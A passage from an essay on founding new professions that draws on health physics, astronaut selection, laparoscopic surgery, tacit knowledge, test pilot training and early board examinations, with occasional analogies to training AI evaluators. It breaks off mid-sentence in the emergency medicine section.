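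Karl Morgan, another of the eight, described his recruitment in an interview that the online forum NukeWorker has reposted. When he protested that he had never heard of health physics, the recruiter replied that the laboratory hadn't either until a few weeks earlier, but that it considered protecting people from intense radiation mainly a physics problem. That judgement about the critical task looks right for some parts of the job.

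| Task | Who already did something similar | What nobody could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Working out shielding | Physicists | Experience with a source as powerful as a reactor |
| Measuring workers' exposure | Physicists and hospital radiation specialists | Reliable instruments that a worker could wear |
| Relating exposure to harm | Hospital radiation specialists | A unit that covered different kinds of radiation |
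| Setting limits | Hospital radiation specialists, for X-rays | Health studies of the new exposures |

The group had to invent much of what it needed. The pocket-sized chambers then in use were prone to error, and Wollan thought that measurement with photographic film "left much to be desired", according to ORAU's *It Belonged to Wollan*. In September 1942 he and a colleague, Norm Goldstein, began developing a better film method, which led to the film badge for measuring a worker's radiation exposure. The group also built a device for measuring fast neutrons. Parker worked on a new unit of dose, the rem. It measures biological effect, whereas the older roentgen measures how strongly X-rays ionise air, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project*. But blood tests remained the best way to investigate a suspected overdose.

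Physicists were well suited to measurement because they could check an instrument against a source of known strength and quickly see whether it was wrong. They had no such check when they set exposure limits, so they made educated guesses. ORNL's *75 years of science and technology* points out that nobody had yet done the health studies behind later dose limits. When the interviewer asked Morgan how the group had determined what exposure was safe, he doubted that it ever had and said it had decided only what it "considered acceptable".

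Formal training began quickly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where several of the Chicago group had moved, started teaching young scientists radiation protection in 1944. A certifying board took much longer, mainly because people disagreed about whether health physics was a profession. In 1952 Saul Harris, who had trained at Oak Ridge, published a letter calling for a separate society. The head of the industrial hygienists' association replied that radiation protection was just a newly prominent part of occupational health. Other health physicists wanted to join the medical physicists or another group.

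In June 1955, at a conference at Ohio State University, Lauriston Taylor gave a talk that asked who counted as a "qualified expert". The audience then voted 180 to 15 to form a society, whose membership committee soon proposed certifying people as well. The society appointed a temporary board in November 1958 and made it permanent in October 1959, according to Moeller (1972), in *History of the American Board of Health Physics*. In June 1960, about 18 years after Wollan's group had formed, 15 candidates took the first examination. The board had also offered certificates without examination to 100 established practitioners, and 80 accepted.

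Medical physics, one of the fields from which health physics drew experts, had had a credential since December 1934, when a radiologists' society certified 17 physicists who then became its examiners (AAPM, 2017). Taylor served on that board and, 24 years later, on the first board of health physics. His colleague William McAdams had started out as a ballistics engineer at a chemicals company, according to AAHP's *McAdams Award Honorees*. An existing field can therefore supply examiners to a new one, but this did not lead to the new board being set up any sooner.

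Health physics also lost some of the expertise it had borrowed from the hospital specialists who helped to found it. Moeller reports that candidates' average marks in X-ray safety ranked seventeenth among twenty topics, and that they tended to skip those questions when they could. Only 2% of applicants worked in hospitals. Moeller attributes the weakness to a decade of concentrating on the nuclear industry, which seems plausible. By 1970 the profession's certificate was not particularly good evidence that someone could make a hospital's X-ray room safe.

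### Test pilots as the first astronauts

NASA began by describing the tasks. In December 1958 its staff drafted a job notice for "research astronaut-candidates", quoted at length in *Project Astronaut?*, part of an official history of the agency. The astronaut would monitor the cabin, help with communications and make scientific observations that instruments could not. They would also be able to operate the capsule's controls and begin the descent from orbit. But the staff acknowledged in the notice that early flights would be possible with nobody aboard, so it was not obvious which of these tasks was critical.

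The notice therefore invited applications from scientists, engineers, doctors and people who had operated aircraft, balloons or submarines. Applicants had to be men aged 25 to 40, under 5 feet 11 inches tall, with a degree. They also had to show that they would accept danger, tolerate severe conditions and react well in an emergency. They could show this through test flying, but parachuting, mountain climbing or deep-sea diving might also count.

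NASA never issued the notice. Over the Christmas holidays President Eisenhower decided that the existing pool of military test pilots was sufficient. In early January officials reduced the requirements to seven:

- age under 40
- height under 5 feet 11 inches
- excellent physical condition
- a bachelor's degree or equivalent
- graduation from a test pilot school
- 1,500 hours of flying time
- qualification as a jet pilot

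Much of the appeal of test pilots as astronauts was administrative. NASA notes that the government already had their records and that they had passed security clearances and medical screening. The agency was also relieved to avoid an open call for volunteers. George Low, its chief of manned space flight, argued that the mission might depend on the pilot's actions, either as planned or as a backup when something failed, and that a jet test pilot seemed best suited to that job. Some test pilots disagreed and said that the man in the capsule would be little more than "spam in a can".

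NASA's *Project Mercury Overview* gives the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | Men |
|---|---|
| Service records screened | 508 |
| Met the minimum standards | 110 |
| Reported to Washington | 69 |
| Took the first tests and interviews | 56 |
| Still in the running in early March | 36 |
| Agreed to the medical examinations | 32 |
| Went on to the stress tests | 31 |
| Recommended without medical reservations | 18 |
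| Chosen | 7 |

Chance played some part. Officials had divided the 110 men arbitrarily into three groups, and so many in the first two volunteered that officials never invited the 41 men in the third, who met every requirement on paper.

Doctors collected data from more than 30 laboratory tests, and the candidates endured heat, vibration and loud noise, put their feet in ice water and blew up balloons until they were exhausted. But the medical examinations eliminated only one of the 32. That left too many candidates, so Charles Donlan, who led the selection, and his colleagues relied on technical qualifications instead. NASA's account suggests that the interviews mattered as much as the test scores.

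Military aviation had probably already done most of the selecting by removing pilots who were unhealthy or who panicked. An employer who borrows from a demanding occupation benefits from its screening without having to repeat it. But the candidates are then so similar that it is hard to learn which of their qualities the new job needs.

The decision excluded the scientists, doctors, submariners and divers who would have been eligible under the draft notice, along with all civilian pilots. It also excluded every Army pilot, because none whose record the screeners checked had graduated from a test pilot school. The draft notice had already excluded women. The final list did not mention sex, but it still excluded them because the armed forces had no female test pilots. Some people at NASA regretted that a civilian programme would take only military men.

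Whether test pilots were a good match for Project Mercury depends on which task was critical. If the main danger was an automatic system failing in flight, they had practised almost exactly the right thing. Their advantages were less obvious for making astronomical or physiological observations. Mercury flew only test pilots, so nobody can compare them with, say, submariners with the same training.

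### What surgeons' conversion to keyhole surgery cost

Surgeons who had spent years removing gallbladders must have looked like ideal candidates to perform laparoscopic cholecystectomy, a keyhole version of the operation done through small cuts with a camera and long, narrow instruments. The patients, the disease and the anatomy were all the same.

Gibbs and Auerbach write in *Learning Curves for New Procedures* that the new technique required surgeons to interpret a flat, magnified video image and do familiar things, such as stitching, with unfamiliar movements. They think the technique is hard to learn mainly because the surgeon's hands never touch the tissue.

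Practising surgeons often learned it on a course of two or three days, with animals and laboratory exercises. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a sensible sequence after the course, in which the surgeon assisted a colleague, then operated under supervision and finally operated alone. Many surgeons seem to have skipped the steps between the course and operating alone. *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, a 2026 review, says that most took a course of one to three days without structured supervision and then returned to independent practice.

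The worst common error was damaging the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. This happened in fewer than 0.2% of open operations, according to the same review, but the rate rose to between 0.5% and 1.5% in the early 1990s. *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports that New York's health department estimated the rate of serious injury might be about 15 times that of open surgery. The department reminded hospitals that they were responsible for checking surgeons' credentials.

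Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The Learning Curve for Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, measured how the risk of bile duct injury changed with practice. They studied 55 members of the Southern Surgeons Club, who had performed 8,839 of the operations and injured the bile duct in 15 patients. Using a statistical model, Moore and Bennett estimated the risk at 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17% in the fiftieth, and predicted that 90% of injuries would happen in a surgeon's first 30 cases. Experience with the new procedure was the only significant predictor of injury. Surgeons' age, practice size and hospital type had no significant effect on how quickly they learned.

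The average over all 8,839 operations was also 0.17%. A hospital that looked only at its average could have thought the operation about as safe as open surgery, even though the first patients faced a much higher risk. Fifteen injuries are too few to determine the curve's shape precisely, but Gibbs and Auerbach cite a Belgian study with a similar pattern, in which the injury rate was 1.3% for surgeons with fewer than 50 cases and 0.35% after that. The title of Reitano's 2021 review, *Learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy has not been defined*, is a caution against treating any particular number of cases as the point where a surgeon becomes safe.

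Experience with open surgery seems to have done little to prevent adverse events when surgeons were learning the keyhole operation. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a comparison of senior surgeons with chief residents, who were still finishing their training, while both groups were learning it. The residents had far less operating experience and more complex patients, but a similar rate of adverse events.

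In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) analysed 252 injuries using surgeons' notes, X-rays and 22 videotapes. They attributed 97% of the injuries primarily to a visual illusion and 3% to clumsy technique. Typically, the surgeon mistook the main bile duct for the smaller duct that leads to the gallbladder, carefully cleared the tissue around it and deliberately cut it. In open surgery, surgeons can feel the shape of a structure that tissue hides from view. Way and colleagues think that losing this information contributed more to the injuries than any other feature of laparoscopic surgery, and they suspect that surgeons had never fully appreciated how much they relied on it.

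An old habit can fail without anyone noticing, because a surgeon who has always identified the ducts correctly has little reason to start doubting it. In three-quarters of the cases Way and colleagues reviewed, surgeons finished the operation without suspecting an injury. Routine X-rays taken during surgery showed the problem in 43 cases, and surgeons interpreted only nine of them correctly. Way and colleagues knew that every case had gone wrong, so the clues probably look more obvious in their account than they did during surgery.

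Inexperience does not explain all of the injuries, however. Archer and colleagues surveyed American surgeons for *Bile duct injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2001), and 1,661 replied. Those who had learned the keyhole operation after their residency were 39% more likely to report at least one injury than those who had learned it during residency, after allowing for the number of operations. But around a third of the injuries in both groups happened after the surgeon had already done more than 200. Some of the danger evidently came from the technique itself. (Only 45% of the surgeons returned the questionnaire, and they may have under-reported their own mistakes.)

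Clinical trials eventually found that keyhole surgery caused fewer complications overall than open surgery, so surgeons were right to adopt it, but better conversion training would probably have prevented some of the injuries along the way. In a Japanese study that Gibbs and Auerbach review, eight surgeons did ten supervised operations as part of their training, while another eight had only two observed sessions. Major complications later occurred in 0.5% of the first group's operations and 2% of the second's.

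### Which overlap matters most

The surgeons' background matched the new job in subject matter and prestige, but they lacked practice at recognising anatomy on a screen without touching it. Evidence from elsewhere in surgery suggests that overlap in the critical task is a better guide to choosing experts than subject matter or prestige.

Keyhole liver surgery allows a fairly direct comparison, because either liver specialists or surgeons skilled in keyhole techniques can take it up. *Early adoption of laparoscopic liver surgery in Poland* compares the two groups over each surgeon's first 60 operations. Surgeons with a mainly keyhole background took a median of 210 minutes, against 270 for liver specialists, and more often removed the diseased tissue with a clear margin around it. Complication rates did not differ significantly, so knowing the organ gave the liver specialists no visible advantage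 in safety. This evidence is modest, because the surgeons chose their own careers and patients were not randomly assigned to them.

*The impact of video games on training surgeons in the 21st century* (Rosser and colleagues, 2007) tested 33 surgeons and residents on three video games and then on keyhole surgery exercises. The best third of the players made 47% fewer errors in the exercises than the worst third and finished 39% faster. Years of training and the number of keyhole operations performed were poor predictors, according to Patient Care Online's *video games hone laparoscopic surgery skills*. The exercises measured dexterity rather than the judgement that keeps a patient safe, so skill at games wouldn't qualify someone to operate. But both activities involve controlling something through a screen, and skill at the games predicted performance on the exercises better than surgical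 experience did.

Skills can fail to transfer even between closely related techniques. Gibbs and Auerbach report that surgeons who already knew keyhole methods still needed 25 to 30 cases to become proficient at a keyhole operation for acid reflux. The same problem later arose with robotic surgery. In *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024) studied 4,443 American surgeons who had started removing gallbladders with a robot. They estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the bile duct injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery, but 87% of the surgeons did fewer than ten. Some used this familiar operation to learn the robot, which exposed patients to extra risk when a safer method was available.

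Subject knowledge still matters. A surgeon has to know which patients should not have the operation, and Parker's hospital experience presumably helped the Chicago group to think about living tissue. But people often discover the critical task only after the injuries start. One way to find it earlier is to ask what information experts rely on in their original field without thinking about it, and whether they will still have it in the new job. For example, a security tester who judges AI models is used to finding out whether a system has a weakness, but not whether a model failed because someone set up the test badly.

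An employer can also give people from several fields the same proficiency test before deciding where to recruit. This could have been done in surgery by asking candidates to identify ducts in recorded operations. It would not have helped the Metallurgical Laboratory set its dose limits, because nobody in any field knew which doses were safe. The laboratory could recruit people able to do the research, but it had to work with unproven limits until they finished.

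## Training apprentices when there are few masters

Incumbents and borrowed experts can start a profession, but someone then has to train the people who follow them. Before schools or textbooks exist, newcomers usually learn through apprenticeship, doing parts of the real job and getting corrected as they work.

An apprentice learns things that a manual rarely contains. Writers of manuals include only what they think is worth mentioning, but an apprentice also sees what the master does without thinking. The master can spot errors that the apprentice would not have known to ask about. Apprentices who watch many cases also learn what normal results look like, so they notice strange ones.

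Some of this knowledge could go into a handbook once somebody noticed it, but some may be impossible to put into words. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which children learn mainly by trying. It would help a new profession to know which kind it has, because a handbook can replace the master only for the first kind.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

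Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. The hard part was getting an even electrical discharge through the gas, because electricity tends to arc at that pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", had one running in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

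In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. It was easy to tell which laboratories had succeeded, because their lasers worked.

- Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports. Several had tried.
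- Two attempts failed when people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.
- The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people moving between them. Four of the twelve main transfers of knowledge involved someone working at another laboratory for a longer period.
- A single visit was often not enough. People went home, failed, and then telephoned or visited again.

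This is partly because the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. A scientist at Origin realised that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer (its tendency to resist changes in current), which people then thought was insignificant. He noticed only because of his previous experience. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives a similar example. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, making its lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

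The other obstacle was secrecy. The laboratories felt that they were competing, and some scientists would answer any question but volunteer nothing, which works well against visitors who don't know what to ask. The early articles mainly served to establish who had been first, and a member of Origin told Collins that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Personal contact helped because people were more open with friends and with those who had something to offer in return. Only one of the twelve links started with just a letter, and it was fragile until the two laboratories arranged student placements.

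The secrecy makes the study weaker evidence for tacit knowledge. If authors left out details on purpose, failures to build the laser from their articles don't show that the details couldn't be written down. For instance, one sentence could have told builders to keep the capacitor's lead short. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers. When he wrote, an American laboratory was trying to follow it and had begun by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. He did not yet know whether the laboratory would succeed.

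When a technique is new, people don't yet know which details matter, so they can't write a complete manual. Newcomers therefore seem to need help from someone who has made the technique work. Elicitation is probably at this stage now.

The stage can last a long time. Russian physicists measured the "quality factor" of sapphire, which describes how slowly it loses energy as it vibrates. Nobody in the West repeated their results until 1999, about twenty years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, blames at least some of this delay on a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

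### Whether nuclear weapons designers' skill could die out

If some skills pass only from person to person, a profession could lose them by failing to train successors. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, after interviewing nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories.

Nuclear weapon designers had plenty of explicit knowledge. The physics was well established, and a typical American computer program for designing weapons had between 100,000 and a million lines of code. But the programs were approximations, and designers adjusted them to fit the results of nuclear tests. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25% of it. They also had to judge which parts of a program to trust, and how a weapon's age or temperature would affect it. One designer tried to put all this into a classified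 textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

Younger designers learned by working with older ones, and asked people with test experience to review their results. Interviewees estimated that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be really trained. One thought there were only about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that the first bomb's designers badly underestimated the work. They recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The first plan for the laboratory, in late 1942, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000.

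"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) concludes that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations, the skill might vanish. People could still build the weapons later, but they would have to reinvent much of the work, and in this sense nuclear weapons could be "uninvented".

One objection is that the skill had already spread to countries whose designers had no American master to learn from. Five states besides the United States had tested nuclear weapons, despite efforts to stop people moving between programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that even the Soviet and British programmes, which began by trying to copy an American design, ended up reinventing much of it. The Soviet programme did so despite having a detailed description of the bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs.

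That is good evidence that documents weren't enough, but it also shows that reinvention works. Losing the designers would therefore cause a delay, perhaps a fairly short one. Later designers would know that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to build, and they could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge these advantages and don't rule out an easier route to a crude weapon.

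Their interviews better support the narrower worry that designers who never see a test cannot find out whether their judgement is any good. American laboratories have since trained a new generation using supercomputers and smaller experiments instead of nuclear explosions. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that senior managers think this work builds and tests judgement as nuclear testing once did, though others dispute this. Without the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, an apprentice can learn to agree with a master even when both are wrong.

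### How test pilots' apprenticeship became a school

Before the Second World War, Britain's Aeroplane and Armament Experimental Establishment recruited good pilots from Royal Air Force squadrons and trained them on the job, each learning from someone more experienced. Johnson says in *Test Pilot* (1986) that this worked well enough because there were few prototypes to test and most of the aircraft were simple.

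The war brought far more work. The establishment moved to Boscombe Down in Wiltshire in September 1939 and soon had 64 aircraft. By May 1945 it had 186, including 23 with the school. The workload had become critical by the end of 1942, but even experienced pilots from operational squadrons usually needed at least a year with the test squadrons before they could contribute much.

Test pilots' deaths were another reason for a school. The Gisborne Herald's *Empire School* (1946) called their wartime casualties alarmingly high, and AirForces Monthly's *Testing times* gives this as Air Marshal Sir Ralph Sorley's reason for founding the school. Johnson puts more weight on the shortage of trained people. The two problems made each other worse, since a fatal crash could kill one of the few people able to teach.

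The RAF had plenty of pilots, but it needed ones who could write a reasoned report on why an aircraft was hard to control. Johnson adds that pilots with the rare grade of "Exceptional" often made poor candidates, because they could fly a badly designed aircraft with little difficulty and then report that it was satisfactory. A trained test pilot would ask whether the aircraft was manageable for an average squadron pilot, who might have 200 hours' experience and be tired, frightened or wounded. AI evaluators face a similar problem when an expert gets dangerous help from a model and has to judge whether a novice could have done the same.

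No test pilots' school existed anywhere, so nobody could staff this one with graduates. The establishment's commandant appointed G. Maclaren Humphreys, a civilian physicist who worked there, as the only ground instructor. He chose Wing Commander Charles Slee, who led the flight that tested heavy bombers, to command the school. Slee and Humphreys drafted the syllabus. Three weeks before the school was due to open, Slee delivered a transport aircraft intended for George VI and stayed with it to fly the king around North Africa. The commandant then turned to Squadron Leader "Sammy" Wroath, who led the fighter-testing flight. Wroath said he wouldn't volunteer but would do the job if ordered to.

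Eighteen students started in June 1943. One of them, the bomber pilot Hedley Hazelden, noticed that they were all capable but that their commanding officers had been remarkably willing to let them go. His own had grown tired of his constant requests for a transfer. A new school that relies on nominations can easily get the people whom others want to lose. That doesn't seem to have done much harm here, and Hazelden later became chief test pilot at the aircraft manufacturer Handley Page. Mathematics was a bigger problem, and five students left in the first week because they could not keep up.

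The course lasted eight months and combined lectures with flying exercises and visits to aircraft and engine manufacturers. It was meant to produce pilots who could join a test programme without further training. They had to be able, for example, to put a prototype into a spin and calmly note how it behaved.

According to Johnson, the school was still using essentially the same syllabus for its 44th course in the 1980s. Students on that course measured errors in instrument readings, tested aircraft for stability, and practised stalls and spins. They also wrote reports, which the staff corrected. At the end, each team assessed an aircraft that the staff had chosen and presented its findings. Much of this is still apprenticeship, since students do real testing tasks and experienced people correct them. But a school can give everyone the same exercises and theory, so what students learn depends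 less on which master they get.

The school took the name Empire Test Pilots' School in 1944. By December 1946 it had trained 100 pilots, and about 1,000 people were applying for each course of fewer than 40 places. The US Army Air Forces also opened a school in 1944, modelled on the British one, to replace informal training on the job, according to the Air Force Test Center's *September 9, 1944*.

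In 1961 the US Air Force needed to train aerospace research pilots, and again had nobody who had taught such a course. Air Force Flight Test Center's *June 5, 1961* records that four of the five students in the first class were permanent members of the existing Test Pilot School, and that the class gave the instructors valuable teaching experience. This seems a sensible way to start, because instructors can find out which exercises don't work before using them with newcomers.

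### Turning a pilot's judgement into a rating

Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight* explains that trained pilots can still disagree about the same aircraft, partly because each unconsciously compares it with others they have flown. One pilot might call an aircraft difficult when another would call it normal.

George Cooper, NASA's chief research test pilot at its Ames centre, and Robert Harper, an engineering test pilot at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published a scale to make such opinions comparable. The pilot uses it to rate how an aircraft handles during a particular task (Cooper and Harper, 1969, *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*). The test team first sets standards for "desired" and "adequate" performance. For a landing, desired performance might be touching down within 100 feet of a mark, and adequate performance within 300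 feet.

After flying the task, the pilot answers up to three questions in order:

1. Is the aircraft controllable? If the pilot would lose control during some part of the task, the rating is 10.
2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9, and the aircraft's deficiencies require improvement.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If it is, the rating is 1, 2 or 3.

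The pilot then chooses a number within the group, based mostly on "compensation", the extra effort needed to make up for the aircraft's faults.

| Rating | What the pilot found |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Desired performance, with compensation not a factor |
| 3 | Desired performance with minimal compensation |
| 4 | Desired performance with moderate compensation |
| 5 | Adequate performance with considerable compensation |
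| 6 | Adequate performance with extensive compensation |
| 7 | Adequate performance out of reach, but control not in question |
| 8 | Considerable compensation needed just to keep control |
| 9 | Intense compensation needed just to keep control |
| 10 | Loss of control during part of the task |

If a pilot always lands within 300 feet of the mark but rarely within 100, and has to work considerably harder than the task should require, the aircraft gets a rating of 5. It is controllable and the performance is adequate, but the handling needs improvement.

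The scale partly solves the problem of the "Exceptional" pilot, because someone who lands perfectly still has to report how much effort it took. It also ties the rating to a task. *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, Harper and Cooper's 1984 lecture, gives the example of the Wright brothers, whose aeroplane handled adequately for the task at hand until they could make longer flights and altered its handling.

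The numbers give only an order, so an average of several pilots' ratings can mislead. The step from 3 to 4 changes the verdict from satisfactory to needing improvement, while the step from 1 to 2 changes very little. The scale standardises how pilots report their sense of effort, but that sense remains tacit, and they still have to learn to notice it. Pilots who trained together may agree because they share habits. AI evaluators could borrow the basic idea by recording how much help they gave a model separately from how far it got.

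### How fast a few masters can multiply

Suppose a profession has some mentors, and each trains *k* apprentices in a training cycle. A share *s* of the apprentices stay in the profession afterwards, and a share *a* of the mentors leave during the cycle. For each mentor at the start, there are then 1 − *a* mentors and *ks* new practitioners at the end. If the new practitioners can all become mentors in the next cycle, the profession grows each time by a factor of:

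1 − a + ks

The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Good retention | Poor retention |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Apprentices per mentor (*k*) | 2 | 2 |
| Share of apprentices who stay (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Share of mentors who leave (*a*) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Growth factor | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| People after one cycle | 180 | 110 |
| People after two cycles | 324 | 121 |

Mentors take on the same number of apprentices in both cases, so the difference comes from how many people stay. For every person it adds over the two cycles, the profession trains 2.5 apprentices with good retention and 20 with poor retention. The profession grows only if *ks* is greater than *a*.

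A profession can also lose experience while its headcount grows. In the second case, it has 21 more people than at the start, but only 36 of the original 100 mentors remain.

The formula is optimistic because it counts people as teachers as soon as they finish training. If they have to work for a full cycle first, and leave at the same rate as mentors during it, the totals after two cycles are 224 and 96. The profession with poor retention then shrinks, even though it keeps training people. Two cycles would take sixteen months at the pace of the first test pilots' course, but ten years if a newcomer needs as long as a nuclear weapons designer to become useful.

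Raising *k* is difficult because mentors have other work to do. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that he had stopped his development programme for a year because so many people wanted him to give talks and attend conferences. He travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement. The British laboratory that helped most of the others also became less accessible as enquiries increased.

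A school is one way to raise *k* without taking up every expert's time. The first test pilots' course had two staff for eighteen students, so *k* was 9. If the thirteen who remained after the first week all became test pilots, *ks* was 6.5. But those students could already fly, so the school only had to teach them how to test. Fellowships for AI evaluators can also teach less if they recruit people who already know security or biology, though somebody still has to supervise the practical work.

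### What a short lineage passes on

Apprentices also learn their masters' mistakes. In the more advanced version of the laser that Collins studied, the electrodes had a carefully curved shape. The laboratory that others learned from supplied equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods worked perfectly well. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

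The mistake survived because the British laboratories learned mostly from a single source and hardly spoke to one another. In eight of the fifteen possible pairs among the other six laboratories, the two did not know of each other's work on the laser. Collins told them the names of the others and even passed on news of useful progress, but no new contacts followed.

A profession is less likely to share a mistake universally if it has several founders who learned independently. As a rough illustration, suppose each founder has a 10% chance of holding a particular wrong belief and passing it on to all their apprentices. With one founder, there is a 10% chance that the whole profession shares the mistake. With three independent founders, the chance is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The average share of people who are wrong is the same in both cases, but with three founders, apprentices who move between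 masters have a good chance of noticing a disagreement and investigating it. Most of this advantage disappears if all three founders learned from the same person.

Test pilot training also came from only a few people, since two men drafted the British school's syllabus and the Americans modelled their school on the British one. Jones says in *Learn to Test, Test to Learn* that the British school's methods and objectives stayed essentially the same until a recent overhaul, and that the 2019 course was the first to use the new syllabi. The original syllabus may have lasted because it was good. Its graduates flew the aircraft they assessed, and squadron pilots flew them afterwards, so people had many chances to notice a bad method. A bad syllabus might last just as long in a profession with less feedback.

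A new profession can partly make up for its short history by having apprentices work under two masters with different backgrounds, or by asking outsiders to repeat some of the work. It can also try breaking inherited rules on purpose, as the laboratory with the banister rail in effect did. These methods suit elicitation better than judgements about catastrophic risk, because a rival team can show that an elicitation rule was wrong by getting better performance from the same model.

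## Building the first examination without certified examiners

Apprenticeships and schools train newcomers, but someone has to determine which of them can do the work. The American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM) had to examine its first candidates before anyone held its certificate, and the people who built the examination left a detailed record of how they tested it.

In late 1974 the American College of Emergency Physicians, a membership organisation, hired an education research office at Michigan State University to develop the examination (Mitchell, 1979, *Evaluation Through Television*). Jack Maatsch led the project. Emergency physicians supplied the medical content and the university the testing specialists, so this was partly another case of borrowing experts from an adjacent field.

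### Deciding what to test

Test builders usually start with a job analysis, which works out what tasks a job involves and how much each one matters. The examination can then sample the tasks in proportion. Downing (1979), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Different Multiple-Choice Item Selection Strategies*, describes how the emergency physicians did this:

1. A task force agreed on a six-page list of the conditions and skills that an emergency physician needs to know.
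2. About 100 of its members marked each entry as essential to test, important, unimportant, or something to take for granted.
3. Each member divided 100 points among 22 broad categories. Heart and circulation problems ended up with 13% of the examination and dental emergencies with 1%.
4. Nearly 100 leading emergency physicians spent about a year writing a detailed sheet on each entry, including the mistakes that doctors commonly make.

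This method measures what leaders of the field think the job involves. Downing remarks that an examination written by a committee of prominent experts is "by definition, content valid", which means only that it covers what experts believe it should. If they all overlook a skill, the examination will omit it. A group of surgeons in 1988 could have listed every step of removing a gallbladder without mentioning how much they relied on touch. Watching ordinary doctors at work and recording what goes wrong would be a useful check on the experts' list.

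Boards still rely heavily on expert opinion. ABPS's *Emergency Medicine Examination Description* bases its outline on an analysis of the topics that practitioners, instructors and other leaders identify as important.

### Writing the cases and training the examiners

The physicians attended workshops on writing questions, then wrote 372 ordinary multiple-choice questions and 136 that were each about an image, such as an X-ray. Another physician reviewed each question, a committee checked the medical content, and the testing specialists edited the wording.

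Maatsch's team also wanted to see how candidates would manage a patient. Specialty boards had once watched candidates examine real hospital patients, but Lindenfeld (1979) explains in *A Comparison of Physician, Resident, and Student Performance* that the scores also depended on how hard the patient's problem was and how much the examiner expected. The team therefore wrote twelve simulations that were the same for everyone. In eight of them, the simulated patient encounters, the candidate managed one patient for 15 minutes, and in the other four, three patients at once for 30 minutes.

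The examiner and candidate sat at a table with a board that laid out the case. The candidate read a short description of the patient and had to ask for everything else. If the candidate ordered an X-ray, the examiner handed it over, and if the candidate gave a drug, the examiner looked up its effect on the board and described it. The examiner also played the patient, the nurse and any colleagues, none of whom helped unless the candidate told them to. Afterwards the examiner rated seven clinical skills on an eight-point scale and ticked off the critical actions, the minimum a doctor had to do to manage the case satisfactorily.

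This design moved much of the expert judgement into writing the case, where several people could argue about it in advance. An examiner who could follow the board did not have to improvise a patient or decide on the spot which actions were essential.

The 24 examiners were emergency physicians, and none of them had passed the examination that they were about to give. They trained for ten hours. They studied their cases, watched a film, practised on each other and marked recordings of candidates. The team took several precautions:

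- Nobody examined candidates on a case that they had written.
- Examiners did not know how much training a candidate had.
- A second examiner independently marked about a quarter of the encounters.

Downing reports that the consistency between the two examiners' marks, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.79 across the twelve cases and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89. In an earlier oral examination that he reviews, consistency was only 0.50. An average of 0.79 is good for people with ten hours' training, though they may have agreed partly because they trained together.

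Examiners can also influence each other during marking, and a second opinion is much less useful if the second examiner has already heard the first. Mitchell had examiners watch recordings together and found that they gave lower marks than the examiner who had been in the room. A follow-up study found that examiners marked differently in groups than alone, so the recording may have made little difference.

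### Trying the examination on groups expected to differ

In a known-groups comparison, researchers give a test to groups that should differ in ability and check whether their scores differ as expected. In October 1977, 94 people each spent about 22 hours taking the new examination in a hotel in Lansing, Michigan.

| Group | People | How the team found them |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who had completed a residency in emergency medicine | 22 | Random draw from physicians whom colleagues had nominated as very competent |
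| Physicians with five years' practice instead | 14 | The same |
| Residents starting their second year of three | 36 | Random draw from lists that programme directors had ranked by competence |
| Fourth-year medical students | 22 | Paid volunteers |

Lindenfeld combined the two groups of physicians and analysed part of the examination. The average scores were:

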